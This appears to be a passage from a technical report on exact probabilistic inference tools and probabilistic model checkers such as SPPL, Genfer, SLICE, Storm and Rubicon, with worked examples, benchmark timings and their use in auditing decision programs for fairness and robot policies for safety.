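PSI has an `assert` statement and reports the probability that the assertion fails, so an auditor can use it to find how often something goes wrong. Conditioning on an exact continuous reading requires a separate command, `cobserve`, and PSI does not check that the programmer has used it correctly. It also does not check that an expected value exists. For example, the ratio of two draws from a normal distribution centred on zero has no expected value, so an agent whose utility was such a ratio would have no expected utility to maximise.

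### Programs that always have an answer

SPPL avoids unsolvable integrals by rejecting the programs that would produce them. It translates each accepted program into a sum-product expression, a graph with three kinds of node. A leaf holds the distribution of a single variable, a product node joins independent parts, and a sum node mixes alternatives with given weights. As in a BDD, repeated parts appear only once.

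Saad and colleagues illustrate this with a standard puzzle about students' grades. A student comes from India or the USA with equal probability. Indian grades run from 0 to 10. One Indian student in ten has a perfect 10, and the others are spread evenly over the range. American grades run from 0 to 4, and 15% of American students have a perfect 4. The grade is therefore partly continuous and partly not, since the exact values 4 and 10 have positive probability. Suppose we learn that either the student is American with a grade above 3, or the grade is strictly between 8 and 10. SPPL passes this condition down the graph:

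- On the Indian branch, the perfect 10 drops out. One fifth of the remaining students have grades between 8 and 10, so the branch keeps a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09.
- On the American branch, the perfect 4 stays, and so does a quarter of the rest. The branch keeps 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25) = 0.181.
- The total is 0.271, so the student is Indian with probability 0.09/0.271, or about 0.33.

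The result is another sum-product expression, with narrower ranges at the leaves and new weights on the branches. Saad and colleagues prove that conditioning in SPPL always produces such an expression if the language can express the event and the event has positive probability. An auditor can therefore keep adding evidence and asking questions without translating the program again. When the evidence is a plain list of conditions on individual variables, conditioning time grows in proportion to the size of the expression.

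SPPL's restrictions follow from this design. Loops need a fixed bound, and a formula for a new variable may transform only one random variable. If a robot's speed and travel time are both continuous and random, SPPL cannot multiply them to get the distance. It cannot express a neural network either, because each unit adds up several inputs. The parameters of a distribution must be constants or variables with finitely many values, which rules out PSI's coin with an unknown bias. Saad and colleagues suggest working around this by cutting the continuous range into intervals and using one representative value for each. SPPL then gives an exact answer for the altered program.

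Even when an exact answer is guaranteed to exist, computing it may take too long. For a hidden Markov model with two layers, the naive expression would have 29 quadrillion nodes, while SPPL's has 1,787 because most of the parts repeat. Without that kind of structure, the expression can grow exponentially, and programmers have no efficient general test to predict whether it will.

### Counts with no upper limit

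For counts, a more convenient formula is the probability generating function. Suppose we flip a fair coin until it lands heads and count the tails. The count is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. The generating function uses these probabilities as the coefficients of a power series:

1/2 + x/4 + x²/8 + … = 1/(2 − x)

The variable x is a placeholder whose exponent marks the count. The expression 1/(2 − x) encodes the infinite list of probabilities. Setting x = 1 adds them up, and the slope at x = 1 is the average count, which is 1 here.

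Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2023), in *Exact Bayesian Inference on Discrete Models via Probability Generating Functions*, built a tool called Genfer on this idea. Genfer programs can draw counts and continuous values from common distributions, branch, form sums of variables with non-negative coefficients, and observe counts. They cannot contain loops, multiply two variables, compare one variable with another, or observe a continuous value.

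Their example is a biologist who wants to know how many animals have moved into a habitat. The number of arrivals, X, has a Poisson distribution (the standard one for independent arrivals) with a mean of 20. The biologist spots each animal with probability 0.1 and sees two of them. Genfer tracks X with the placeholder x and the number of sightings, Y, with y:

- At the start both counts are zero, and the generating function is 1.
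- Drawing X gives e^(20(x − 1)), the generating function of the Poisson distribution.
- Drawing Y replaces x by x(0.1y + 0.9), since each animal is either seen or missed. The result simplifies to e^(2x(y + 9) − 20).
- Observing Y = 2 keeps only the terms that contain y², which leaves 2x²y²e^(18x − 20).
- Setting x and y to 1 gives 2e^(−2), or about 0.27, the probability of seeing exactly two animals. Dividing by it gives the posterior, x²y²e^(18(x − 1)).

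The factor x² represents the two animals that the biologist saw, and e^(18(x − 1)) represents a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18 for the animals she missed. The expected total is therefore still 20. The probability of exactly ten animals is 18⁸e^(−18)/8!, or about 0.0042. The paper gives this probability as 991796451840e^(−18), which is about 15,000, because the hand calculation omits a division by 10!. This error doesn't affect the method.

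The main difficulty for the software is observing large counts. Observing a count of d requires differentiating the generating function d times, and each differentiation can double the length of the formula. Genfer avoids this growth by calculating only the numerical coefficients it needs, without writing out the formula. In the worst case, its running time still grows steeply with the number of variables. If the observed counts add up to 100, each variable beyond the second can multiply the time by 100, so Zaiser and colleagues advise programmers to reuse variables where they can.

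By default, Genfer also rounds numbers as ordinary software does. Early versions lost nearly all precision on some programs with continuous distributions, so Zaiser and colleagues rewrote the formulas. Genfer's results on realistic models are now correct to at least five significant digits. An auditor who needs a firmer guarantee can switch to interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding error, or to exact fractions if the program contains no irrational numbers.

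One of the realistic models is used to detect a change in the rate of coal-mining accidents from 111 real data points. Genfer solved it exactly in less time than standard sampling methods took to approximate it. In another model of the same data, each point comes from one of two accident rates, and the posterior has two separate peaks. Even the most accurate sampling runs found only one of them, and an analyst could not have known from the samples alone that the other was missing.

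Prodigy, which also uses generating functions, can handle loops with no fixed limit on the number of passes. The user supplies an invariant, in effect a claim about the distribution the loop produces, and under certain restrictions Prodigy can check it automatically. *Exact Probabilistic Inference Using Generating Functions* (2023) gives an example with an observation in which the generating function for a counter c is 3c/(4 − c²). Expanding this as a power series shows that the counter is 1 with probability 3/4, 3 with probability 3/16, 5 with probability 3/64, and never even. The same distribution describes how many flips a fair coin needs to land heads, given that the number is odd. Roulette cannot run such a program. In some cases Prodigy can also find the invariant itself. *Exact Bayesian Inference for Loopy Probabilistic Programs using Generating Functions* (2023) tests it on 37 programs,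 16 of which have loops.

Geißler and Winkler (2025), in *Weighted Automata for Exact Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, store a generating function as an automaton rather than a formula. The automaton is a diagram of states joined by weighted arrows, some of which add one to a counter each time they are followed. The probability that the counter ends at n is the total weight of all routes that add exactly n. An arrow that leads back to its own state can be followed any number of times, so a small diagram can represent a count with no upper limit.

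In their example, one in ten of an insurance company's customers is high-risk and files two claims on average, while the others file one. An employee receives a second claim from the same customer. For a low-risk customer, the number of claims follows the coin-flipping distribution above, and for a high-risk customer it is the sum of two such counts. To condition on there being at least two claims, the method combines the diagram with a small automaton that accepts only routes with at least two increments. The accepted low-risk routes have a total weight of 0.9 × 1/4 = 9/40, and the accepted high-risk routes have 0.1 × 1/2 = 2/40. The customer is therefore high-risk with probability 2/11, or about 18%.

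The method covers only programs without loops, and conditions can compare a variable only with a constant. The automaton can also grow exponentially with the length of the program. In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Programming Meets Automata Theory* (2025), Geißler and Winkler describe a prototype that computes the unnormalised weights (9/40 and 2/40) but not the normalised probability (2/11). They had not yet compared its speed with Genfer's or Prodigy's. They hope that more powerful types of automaton will allow comparisons between variables, which would remove a restriction that Genfer shares.

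### Cutting the number line

*Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (Wu, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows when a programmer can replace a sensor's numerical readings with a few labels, as Dice requires, without changing the result. If a program only compares a reading with fixed constants, the result depends only on which interval between those constants the reading falls in. The paper's tool, SLICE, finds the constants and rewrites the program to draw an interval instead of a number.

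For example, a program draws x from the standard bell curve. If x is below 0.8 the program returns whether x is below 0.1, and otherwise it returns whether x is below 2. The constants 0.1, 0.8 and 2 cut the number line into four intervals:

| Interval | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 0.5398 | true |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2483 | false |
| 0.8 to 2 | 0.1891 | true |
| 2 and above | 0.0228 | false |

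The program returns true with probability 0.5398 + 0.1891 = 0.7289. The rewritten program has four outcomes, so Dice or Roulette can run it.

In a longer program, the drawn number may pass through functions, lists and recursive calls before the program compares it with the constant. SLICE handles this with a type system, a set of rules that attaches the relevant constants to each expression. Wu and colleagues prove that, for every program that SLICE accepts and that returns true or false, the original and rewritten versions return true with the same probability.

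SLICE can also rewrite programs whose recursion has no fixed limit. Dice and Roulette cannot run the result, but Storm, a probabilistic model checker, can if the program has finitely many distinct states. One case study chooses four random intervals and then draws random points, with a 10% chance of stopping before each draw. The probability that the points hit all four intervals is 0.034. Given that no point falls into two intervals at once, it drops to 0.000227. Computing the second figure involved 268,878 states and took about 85 seconds, nearly all of it spent constructing them. Wu and colleagues know of no earlier exact system for programs that combine continuous draws, unbounded recursion and functions that take other functions as inputs. They add that more intervals would make their current construction infeasibly large.

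SLICE cannot do arithmetic on continuous values or compare two of them, so it cannot analyze a program for a robot that switches to whichever of two sensors gives the higher reading. If every run has to match an exact continuous reading, which has probability zero, SLICE returns an empty distribution. The auditor then knows that something is wrong and can observe a narrow range instead, such as 19.9 to 20.1 degrees.

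### Measured speeds

SPPL could express 14 of the 21 programs in PSI's original benchmark set, and it was faster on the programs that both could solve. Saad and colleagues report that SPPL took 84 seconds and PSI 244 to recognise digits in ten datasets. The times were 31 and 1,073 seconds for a clinical trial, and 0.5 and 1,829 seconds for a small model that switches between hidden states. SPPL took 75 seconds on a larger version of the student-interview program, while PSI ran out of memory at 64 gigabytes. Part of SPPL's advantage is that it translates a program once for all ten datasets, while PSI starts again for each.

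Zaiser and colleagues compared Genfer with PSI, Dice and Prodigy on eleven of the PSI programs. Most are so small that every tool finishes in a fraction of a second, but on the digit program, with exact fractions, Genfer took 0.11 seconds, Dice 2.7, Prodigy 31 and PSI 146. On a clinical trial program with continuous unknowns, Genfer took 19 minutes with exact fractions and 2.5 minutes with rounded numbers, while PSI did not finish within an hour. Prodigy's speed depends heavily on its algebra library. In *Exact Bayesian Inference for Loopy Probabilistic Programs using Generating Functions*, Prodigy took 2 seconds on a small burglar-alarm program with one library and 0.012 seconds with another.

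Wu and colleagues ran several tools on one computer with a limit of 120 seconds. Five of their eight benchmarks exist in two versions, the original and one in which a programmer has replaced continuous probabilities with a finite set so that SPPL can accept it. SLICE and SPPL ran only the finite version. The times are in seconds:

| Benchmark | SLICE + Dice | SLICE + Roulette | SPPL | PSI, finite version | PSI, original |
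|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClickGraph | 1.5 | over 120 | over 120 | over 120 | over 120 |
| ClinicalTrial | 1.6 | 5.0 | 17.9 | over 120 | 1.9 |
| CoinBias | 0.47 | 0.59 | 2.4 | 20.1 | 0.37 |
| SurveyUnbias | 75.2 | 0.65 | 3.5 | over 120 | over 120 |
| TrueSkill | 0.75 | 68.7 | 32.9 | over 120 | 0.07 |

SLICE with Dice is the fastest on most of the finite versions, but on SurveyUnbias it is more than a hundred times slower than SLICE with Roulette. PSI looks impractical on the finite versions but good on three of the originals. Replacing one smooth formula with twenty separate cases speeds up a tool that works with finite choices but slows down one that works with algebra. An auditor whose tool is too slow might therefore do better to rewrite the program in a different form or switch tools than to wait.

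The finite versions also differ slightly from the original models. The ClickGraph program draws a probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses it to decide whether two links are similar. The finite version rounds that probability up to the next multiple of 0.05. Before any data is observed, this raises the probability that two links are similar from 0.5 to 0.525, and every tool that finishes will give an exact answer based on 0.525. SLICE adds no error here, since a programmer did the rounding beforehand.

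### Checking decision programs for fairness

The clearest published use of these tools for auditing is checking whether a decision program treats groups of people alike. The developers of FairSquare, a verification tool from 2017, turned the question into a calculation on two programs. The decision program takes a job applicant's details and returns "hire" or "reject". The population program generates random applicants, each with a group, a level of qualification and other features. The fairness ratio is

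P(hired | minority and qualified) / P(hired | not minority and qualified)

Both the numerator and the denominator are conditional probabilities, so any exact inference tool that accepts the combined program can calculate them. The decision program counts as fair if the ratio is greater than 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance the auditor chooses. If a program hires 45% of qualified minority applicants and 60% of other qualified applicants, the ratio is 0.75. The program passes with a tolerance of 0.3 but fails with 0.2.

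Saad and colleagues tested SPPL on five decision trees from FairSquare's benchmark set. A decision tree is a chain of if-statements, and these trees, which were learned from data, contain 4 to 44 if-statements each. Each tree comes with three population programs. In one, the applicants' features are independent. The other two are Bayesian networks, in which some features depend on others. That makes 15 tasks, about a third of the benchmark set. The rest involve neural networks and support-vector machines, which combine several numerical inputs and so violate SPPL's restrictions.

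FairSquare and VeriFair, a later tool, can handle those other classifiers because they approximate the ratio. FairSquare looks for the regions of applicants that the program would hire and estimates their probability by filling them with boxes. VeriFair generates random applicants until its estimate is precise enough for a verdict. SPPL and VeriFair reached the same verdict on all 15 tasks, and FairSquare agreed with them on the 14 that it finished, but the times (in seconds) differed greatly. Seven of the tasks show the pattern:

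| If-statements | Population | Verdict | FairSquare | VeriFair | SPPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | independent | unfair | 1.4 | 16.0 | 0.01 |
| 14 | independent | fair | 2.7 | 105 | 0.03 |
| 16 | independent | fair | 4.1 | 13.6 | 0.03 |
| 16 | network 1 | unfair | 12.3 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 44 | independent | fair | 15.6 | 23.1 | 0.05 |
| 44 | network 1 | unfair | 264 | 19.8 | 0.09 |
| 44 | network 2 | unfair | timed out | 20.1 | 0.09 |

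The paper's headline speedup of up to 3,500 times comes from the tree with 14 if-statements, where VeriFair took 105 seconds and SPPL took 0.03. That figure probably leaves out the time SPPL spent translating the program. When Wu and colleagues repeated the SPPL runs, they timed the translation separately from the fairness calculation. On the same task, the calculation took 0.024 seconds, close to the 2021 figure, but the translation took another 0.153. Counting both, SPPL would be roughly 600 times faster than VeriFair, though the two experiments used different computers. SPPL's times also vary much less from task to task than VeriFair's.

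Wu and colleagues also tested much larger trees. With 1,000 if-statements, SLICE with Dice took about 6 seconds and SPPL took 18 to 36, depending on the population. With 2,000, SLICE with Dice took 31 to 35 seconds and SPPL took 46 to 88. Neither could handle 5,000. PSI had already exceeded the two-minute limit on most of the small trees. Exact tools can therefore easily handle real decision trees of moderate size, but not neural networks.

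### What a fairness verdict assumes

In the table, the trees with 16 and 44 if-statements are fair for one population and unfair for another. Each tree's code is the same in every row, and only the population program, which describes who applies, changes.

Suppose, for example, that a program hires everyone who lives within 10 kilometres of the office and does not use an applicant's group. If distance is independent of group and qualification, the same share of qualified applicants in each group lives close enough, say 60%, and the ratio is exactly 1. But if 63% of the qualified majority applicants and only 42% of the qualified minority applicants live within 10 kilometres, the ratio falls to 0.67, and the program fails at any tolerance below a third. A population program with independent features rules out this kind of indirect discrimination by assumption. The benchmark's two trees were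 judged fair under that assumption but unfair under both of the more realistic kinds of population.

A population program learned from data may still be inaccurate. The data may describe past applicants rather than future ones, and may include few records for a small minority group, even though that group determines one of the ratio's two terms. The auditor also has to decide who counts as qualified. If the only available measure is a manager's rating and the managers were biased, the ratio compares groups already filtered by that bias.

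The definition requires the ratio to be greater than 1 − ε but sets no upper limit, so a program that hired every qualified minority applicant and almost nobody else would pass. An auditor who wants to detect unequal treatment in both directions also has to calculate the inverse ratio. The definition also covers only qualified applicants and averages over all of them, so a tree can pass while treating some smaller group within the minority badly.

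In tests by Wu and colleagues, SPPL took about 1.4 seconds in total for the tree with 44 if-statements and the first network. At that rate, an auditor who is uncertain about the population could try a hundred possible populations in under three minutes and report which ones make the tree unfair.

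## Probabilistic model checking of systems that run over time

Each decision tree in the last section makes one decision per applicant. A robot acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it can do next. Probabilistic model checkers calculate properties of such sequences of choices and random outcomes, such as the probability that the robot ever runs out of power or the average number of actions it needs to finish a job.

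The best-known of these tools are PRISM and Storm, which can also read PRISM's modelling language. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), a check can end in three ways: the property holds, it fails, or the tool runs out of computing resources. Much of the research in this field is aimed at keeping tools from running out of resources.

### A robot with a battery

Suppose the cleaning robot starts in a dirty room with a charged battery. Scrubbing cleans the room half the time, and otherwise leaves the room dirty and the battery low. With a low battery, the robot can scrub once more, which again works half the time and otherwise leaves the battery flat. It can also return to its dock and recharge, but one trip in ten ends with a flat battery on the way. In PRISM's language:

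```
mdp
module robot
  // 0: dirty, 1: dirty with low battery, 2: clean, 3: battery flat
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [scrub]    s=0  -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.5:(s'=1);
  [scrub]    s=1  -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.5:(s'=3);
  [recharge] s=1  -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [stop]     s>=2 -> 1:true;
endmodule
```

Each command gives an action, the condition under which it is available, and the probabilities of the next states. Two commands apply when s is 1, so the robot has a choice there and the model is an MDP. Larger models have several modules, each with its own variables, and modules that share an action name take that action together.

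The property is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds. Besides `F` for "eventually", it has `G` for "always" and `U` for "until", and `F<=10` means "within ten steps". The query `Pmax=? [ F s=2 ]` returns the highest probability, over all policies, that the room ever becomes clean. A formula such as `G (request => F answer)` holds if an answer follows every request. To check it, the tool builds a small automaton that tracks whether a request is still open, and runs it alongside the model. The tool then computes the probability that the combined system ends up in certain groups of states. The combined system can have as many states as the product of the model's and the automaton's state counts.

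For the robot, let x be the best probability of success from the start, and y the same probability with a low battery. Then

x = 0.5 + 0.5y
y = the larger of 0.5 (scrub) and 0.9x (recharge)

Value iteration solves these equations by starting with x = y = 0 and repeatedly putting the current values into the right-hand sides:

| Round | x | y | Better action with a low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | scrub |
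| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | scrub |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.675 | recharge |
| 4 | 0.838 | 0.675 | recharge |
| 5 | 0.838 | 0.754 | recharge |
| 6 | 0.877 | 0.754 | recharge |

After n rounds, the values are the highest probabilities of success within n actions. A robot with a low battery should recharge if it has three or more actions left, but with two left it should scrub, since recharging would leave time for just one more attempt. The values approach x = 10/11, or about 0.909, and y = 9/11.

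Linear programming gives the same answer by finding the smallest x + y that satisfies x ≥ 0.5 + 0.5y, y ≥ 0.5 and y ≥ 0.9x. Its running time is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the number of states, which is not true of value iteration. But most tools use value iteration because it needs memory only in proportion to the number of states and can work directly on compressed models (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025, *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*).

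Similar equations give expected totals, such as the average number of actions the robot takes until it cleans the room or its battery goes flat. That average is 1.5 if the robot scrubs on a low battery and 2.73 if it recharges. The average number of actions until the room is clean is infinite under either policy, because the battery may go flat first.

### One policy or all of them

Once the auditor fixes a policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and the tool returns a single probability. A robot that always scrubs when its battery is low ends up with a flat battery with probability 0.25. For a robot that always recharges, the probability is 0.091. If the auditor sets a limit of 0.2, the second robot passes, but the MDP fails because at least one policy exceeds the limit.

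An auditor who has the robot's actual decision rule, and knows it won't change, should check that rule. A bound over all policies is better if the policy does not exist yet or if further training could change it, and it is needed if somebody else makes the choices. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a security study in which an attacker makes the choices, and the attacker's best policy is an unexpected sequence of requests that reveals a bank customer's PIN. If the bound over all policies violates the limit, the auditor still has to find out whether the real agent follows one of the bad policies.

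A bound over all policies can be far from the probability under a particular policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) analyses a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Each round, a die tells the player to pick a certain fruit, pick any fruit, or move the raven. Under the best policy for winning, the players win with probability 0.631 and pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.77. A policy that aims only for cherries raises the second probability to 0.91. A bound over all policies would therefore overstate how often players who want to win pick all the cherries.

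An agent's goal may also not fully determine its behaviour. When several policies are equally good, Storm breaks ties arbitrarily and returns one of them. A real agent with the same goal might break ties differently and cause some harm that the returned policy avoids. An auditor can cover this case by using a multi-objective query to find the highest probability of harm among all policies that score at least a given amount. Volk and colleagues use such a query to find the longest average game among policies that win at least 60% of the time.

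The policy can be hard to read, because Storm lists an action for each of the game's 22,469 states. Compressing the list into a decision tree produced a tree with 15 layers. Another tool, PAYNT, searched for a policy that fits in a small tree built from conditions the researchers supplied by hand. Within a minute, it found a simple rule, which is to pick whichever fruit has the most pieces left.

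Volk and colleagues also tested how much the answer depends on the die by replacing the probability of 1/6 for each face with an interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The best achievable winning probability is then 0.43 if the die works against the player and 0.80 if it works in the player's favour. This small uncertainty changes the result much more than the player's strategy does. An auditor who has only rough estimates for a world model should therefore use intervals, even if the tool would return six decimal places for exact probabilities.

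### Stopping too early

Value iteration approaches the answer without quite reaching it, so the tool needs a rule for when to stop. It usually stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold, often one in a million, from one iteration to the next. But values that change slowly may still be far from the answer.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) gives an example with five states. The best action succeeds with probability 0.1, fails with probability 0.1, and otherwise leads back to the start, so it eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, value iteration stops after four rounds and returns 0.42. The error of 0.08 is larger than the threshold.

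Rare events can make the error far worse. Suppose that every minute a robot has a 6 in 10 million chance of developing a fault that makes it cover its sensor, and a 4 in 10 million chance of being retired. The fault comes first with probability 0.6. In the first round, value iteration raises its estimate from 0 to 0.0000006. That change is below one in a million, so the tool stops and reports 0.0000006 as the probability of the fault. Many tools instead measure the change relative to the current value, but value iteration then stops after about 693,000 rounds and reports 0.3, half the true probability.

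These errors are especially dangerous for an auditor because value iteration approaches the answer from below. If the answer is the probability of a failure, stopping early makes the system look safer than it is.

Interval iteration fixes the problem by running a second calculation that starts from 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two calculations' values, so the tool can stop when they are close enough. For the robot with the battery, the upper value of x after six rounds is 0.917 and the table gives a lower value of 0.877, so the answer lies between them. As *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes, the bounds are valid whenever the calculation stops. For the robot with the rare fault, narrowing the gap to one in a million would take about 14 million rounds.

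The upper value can also get stuck. If the robot could wait with a low battery, the equation for y would have y itself as a third option, and an upper value that starts at 1 would never fall. Interval iteration therefore needs a preliminary step that finds every group of states in which a policy can keep the system indefinitely, and merges each group into one state. This step takes extra time and memory.

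Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration first and then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. It then runs one more round starting from the guess, and if no value rises, the guess is a proven upper bound. For the battery robot, a guess of x = 0.92 and y = 0.83 passes because one round lowers the values to 0.915 and 0.828. A guess of 0.90 and 0.81 fails because x rises to 0.905. A successful guess also serves as a certificate, since anybody can check it by repeating that single round without repeating the search.

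Hartmanns and Kaminski tested optimistic value iteration on 94 problems from a standard benchmark set. It was correct wherever a reference answer existed, while ordinary value iteration gave some wrong answers. In most cases it took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration. It was usually faster than interval iteration and than the method of *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), which computes upper bounds as it runs. In theory, optimistic value iteration might never finish, but it finished on every benchmark.

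All these guarantees assume that rounding errors are negligible. Storm can avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions, but this is so much slower that it works only for smaller models. An auditor should ask which method produced a model checker's probability, because several tools still used the unsound rule by default in 2019.

### Too many states

Solving the equations is often the quick part. Hartmanns and Kaminski tried to enlarge several benchmark models until value iteration took more than a second, but the computer ran out of memory while building the list of states.

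The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem called state-space explosion. A program that models twenty rooms, with one Boolean per room for "dirty" and another for "furniture near the sensor", already has 40 variables and up to 2^40 states, or about 1.1 trillion. Value iteration stores a number for each state, and at 8 bytes per number, one list takes about 8.8 terabytes. Ten more Boolean variables would multiply that by 1,024.

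One remedy is to merge states that behave identically, which reduced the fruit-picking game by 95%. Another is symbolic storage, which PRISM and Storm both offer. It uses algebraic decision diagrams, which are like BDDs but have numbers at the ends of their paths. A diagram with 946 nodes can represent all 44,954 of the game's transitions. Symbolic storage works best for systems with many similar parts. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of Bluetooth, whose models had more than 10 billion states each, as a good example of what such regularity makes possible.

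### Fifteen factories

*Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple system that neither ordinary nor symbolic storage handles well. In it, workers at several factories decide each day whether to strike. Each factory has its own probability of starting a strike and its own probability of ending one, and no factory influences another. The task is to compute the probability that all the factories are on strike at the same time within ten days. With a limit of 30 minutes, neither Storm nor PRISM could solve the problem for more than 15 factories.

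A model of fifteen factories has only 32,768 states, which is very few for a model checker, but every state can lead to every other state in one day, so there are more than a billion transitions. Storing them symbolically in a decision diagram doesn't help, because the diagram needs a separate leaf for each distinct probability. The probability of moving from one combination of strikes to another is a product with one factor for each factory, and because the factories all differ, nearly all the products are different too. The diagram for ten factories already has 1.9 million nodes.

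Most of this work is unnecessary. If the question covers only one day and no factory is on strike at first, the answer is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, the product of each factory's probability of starting a strike. Holtzen and colleagues' tool, Rubicon, exploits this structure by translating the PRISM model into a Dice program that runs the model for the given number of steps and returns whether it reached the target. In the BDD that Dice builds from this program, each node stands for one random choice by one factory, so n factories need only 4n different numbers.

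Rubicon handled about ten times as many states as the other tools before it also ran out of time. Because each factory doubles the number of states, this amounts to only three or four more factories. Rubicon kept its advantage when the factories were no longer independent. In one version, rain changes the probability of a strike at every factory. This slowed Storm considerably but hardly affected Rubicon.

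Another test used Herman's protocol, in which a ring of computers flips coins to recover from errors. When all the coins have the same bias, the model is symmetrical and its decision diagrams stay small. When Holtzen and colleagues gave each computer's coin a different bias, Storm's symbolic method ran out of memory with 17 computers, while Rubicon and Storm's ordinary method were unaffected. A realistic agent program is likely to be asymmetrical too, since its probabilities often come from measurements and few will be exactly equal.

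Rubicon can also rerun a model with new probabilities quickly, for the same reason that Dice can. Compiling a model of 15 factories over 15 days took about 40 seconds. Each new set of probabilities then took less than a tenth of that time. Storm's symbolic method could not build the model in half an hour.

On several standard benchmarks, however, Rubicon could not compete with Storm. These include a design for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts (NAND), a protocol for signing contracts (EGL) and a protocol by which computers elect a leader. Results were mixed for BRP, a protocol for sending files over an unreliable connection. Rubicon can also only check properties over a fixed number of steps, because it has to store every path, and it accepts only Markov chains, because Dice cannot represent an open choice. An auditor could use it to check a known policy over a fixed period,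 but not to find the worst case over all policies.

### Speed-ups in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has attacked each part of the process: the equations, the number of states and the hardware.

Chatterjee and colleagues solve the equations faster by guessing the values of a few well-chosen states and solving the rest of the model as if those guesses were correct. One update then shows whether a guess is too high or too low. For the battery robot, guessing y = 0.8 gives x = 0.9, and the update returns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the guess was too low. They prove that, for Markov chains, this method avoids the exponential number of updates that earlier versions of value iteration need in the worst case. In practice the gains are modest. The new method was the fastest on 86 of 474 benchmark problems, by an average factor of at least 1.27. An older method was slightly faster on 83 others, and the new method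 made little difference on the rest.

*Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) presents a tool that reduces the number of states. When the property is fixed, some sequences of steps have the same effect on it as a single step, so the tool replaces each of these sequences with one step and deletes the states in between. On a circuit model with 18.8 million states, it removed more than half the states and cut the total time from 1,055 seconds to 493. The paper also reports an 18-fold speed-up on a contract-signing model, from 6.74 seconds to 0.37. But the tool took only 0.34 seconds on that model with shortcutting switched off, so the gain must come from other steps, such as removing unused labels before calling Storm, and the circuit model is a better guide to what shortcutting can do.

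The largest gains come from graphics processors. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents Tessa, a tool that stores the probabilities of all states in one large array with a dimension for each variable. Tessa never writes out the full table of transitions. For the factories, it would update the array with one small table per factory instead of a billion transitions. Graphics processors are very good at this kind of calculation. Li and colleagues reran one of Rubicon's benchmarks, a set of queues that fill up at random. With ten queues, the largest version that any older tool could solve, Tessa was more than 100 times faster than the next fastest tool.

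Li and colleagues acknowledge that Tessa's running time still grows exponentially. Their graphics card had 11 gigabytes of memory, enough for one array over 30 Boolean variables but not over 31. Like Rubicon, Tessa handles only Markov chains and questions with a fixed number of steps.

### Agents that cannot see the state

In all these models, a policy can depend on the complete state. The cleaning robot from the start of this report could then base its actions on whether the room is clean, even though it has only a sensor reading. If the robot's rule for responding to readings is known and needs only limited memory, ordinary model checking is enough, because the room and the robot's memory together form a Markov chain.

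Suppose the robot scrubs, reads its sensor, and repeats this until the sensor reads "clean". Scrubbing works with probability 0.8, and the sensor is right with probability 0.9. If the room is dirty at the start of a round, it stays dirty and the robot stops with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. It stays dirty and the robot tries again with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Otherwise, the room becomes clean and stays clean. The robot therefore leaves the room dirty with probability 0.02/(1 − 0.18), or about 2.4%.

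The problem is much harder if the auditor wants to know the best or worst that any such robot could do. The model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which a policy can use only the history of actions and observations. The agent's belief, the posterior distribution over the hidden states, contains everything useful in that history. The tool can therefore treat each belief as a state of a new MDP, but there may be infinitely many beliefs. If the robot starts 50% sure that the room is clean, one "clean" reading raises this to 90%, the next to 98.8%, the next to 99.9%, and so on. No algorithm can solve every POMDP for questions with no time limit.

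Storm explores only some of the beliefs and returns a lower and an upper bound. One way to get the lower bound is to give each unexplored belief a value that is never too high, for example the value of a simple fixed policy. The upper bound needs a value that is never too low, such as the value for an agent that sees everything. In the fruit-picking game, Volk and colleagues hid the number of pieces left on each tree, and the two bounds agreed to five decimal places. Hiding the numbers did not lower the players' chance of winning, because they could keep count. When the researchers let somebody secretly steal fruit before the game began, the best winning probability was 0.660, compared with 0.666 for players who could see the trees. The calculation took much longer than the one for the ordinary MDP.

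An auditor who only needs to check a safety limit can often avoid this calculation. Any policy that uses only observations is also a policy for the fully visible model, so the worst case in the visible model is at least as bad as the worst case for the real agent. If the visible model meets the limit, the real agent does too, but a failure in the visible model may depend on information that the agent will never have.

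Another option is to limit the agent's memory. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) study groups of agents whose policies are automata with a fixed number of memory states. They prove that an algorithm can check such systems, even when each agent sees only part of the state and every transition probability may be slightly wrong. They analyze how hard the problem is in theory but do not provide a tool. Limited memory is a reasonable assumption for many real agents, since every physical computer has finite memory, but the limit has to be small for the calculation to be practical.

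### What people have checked

Published models vary enormously in size. The last column shows how many Boolean variables it would take to give each state its own label:

| Model | States | Boolean variables | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-picking game | 22,469 | 15 | Volk and colleagues |
| Contract signing | 115,710 | 17 | Matsumoto and colleagues |
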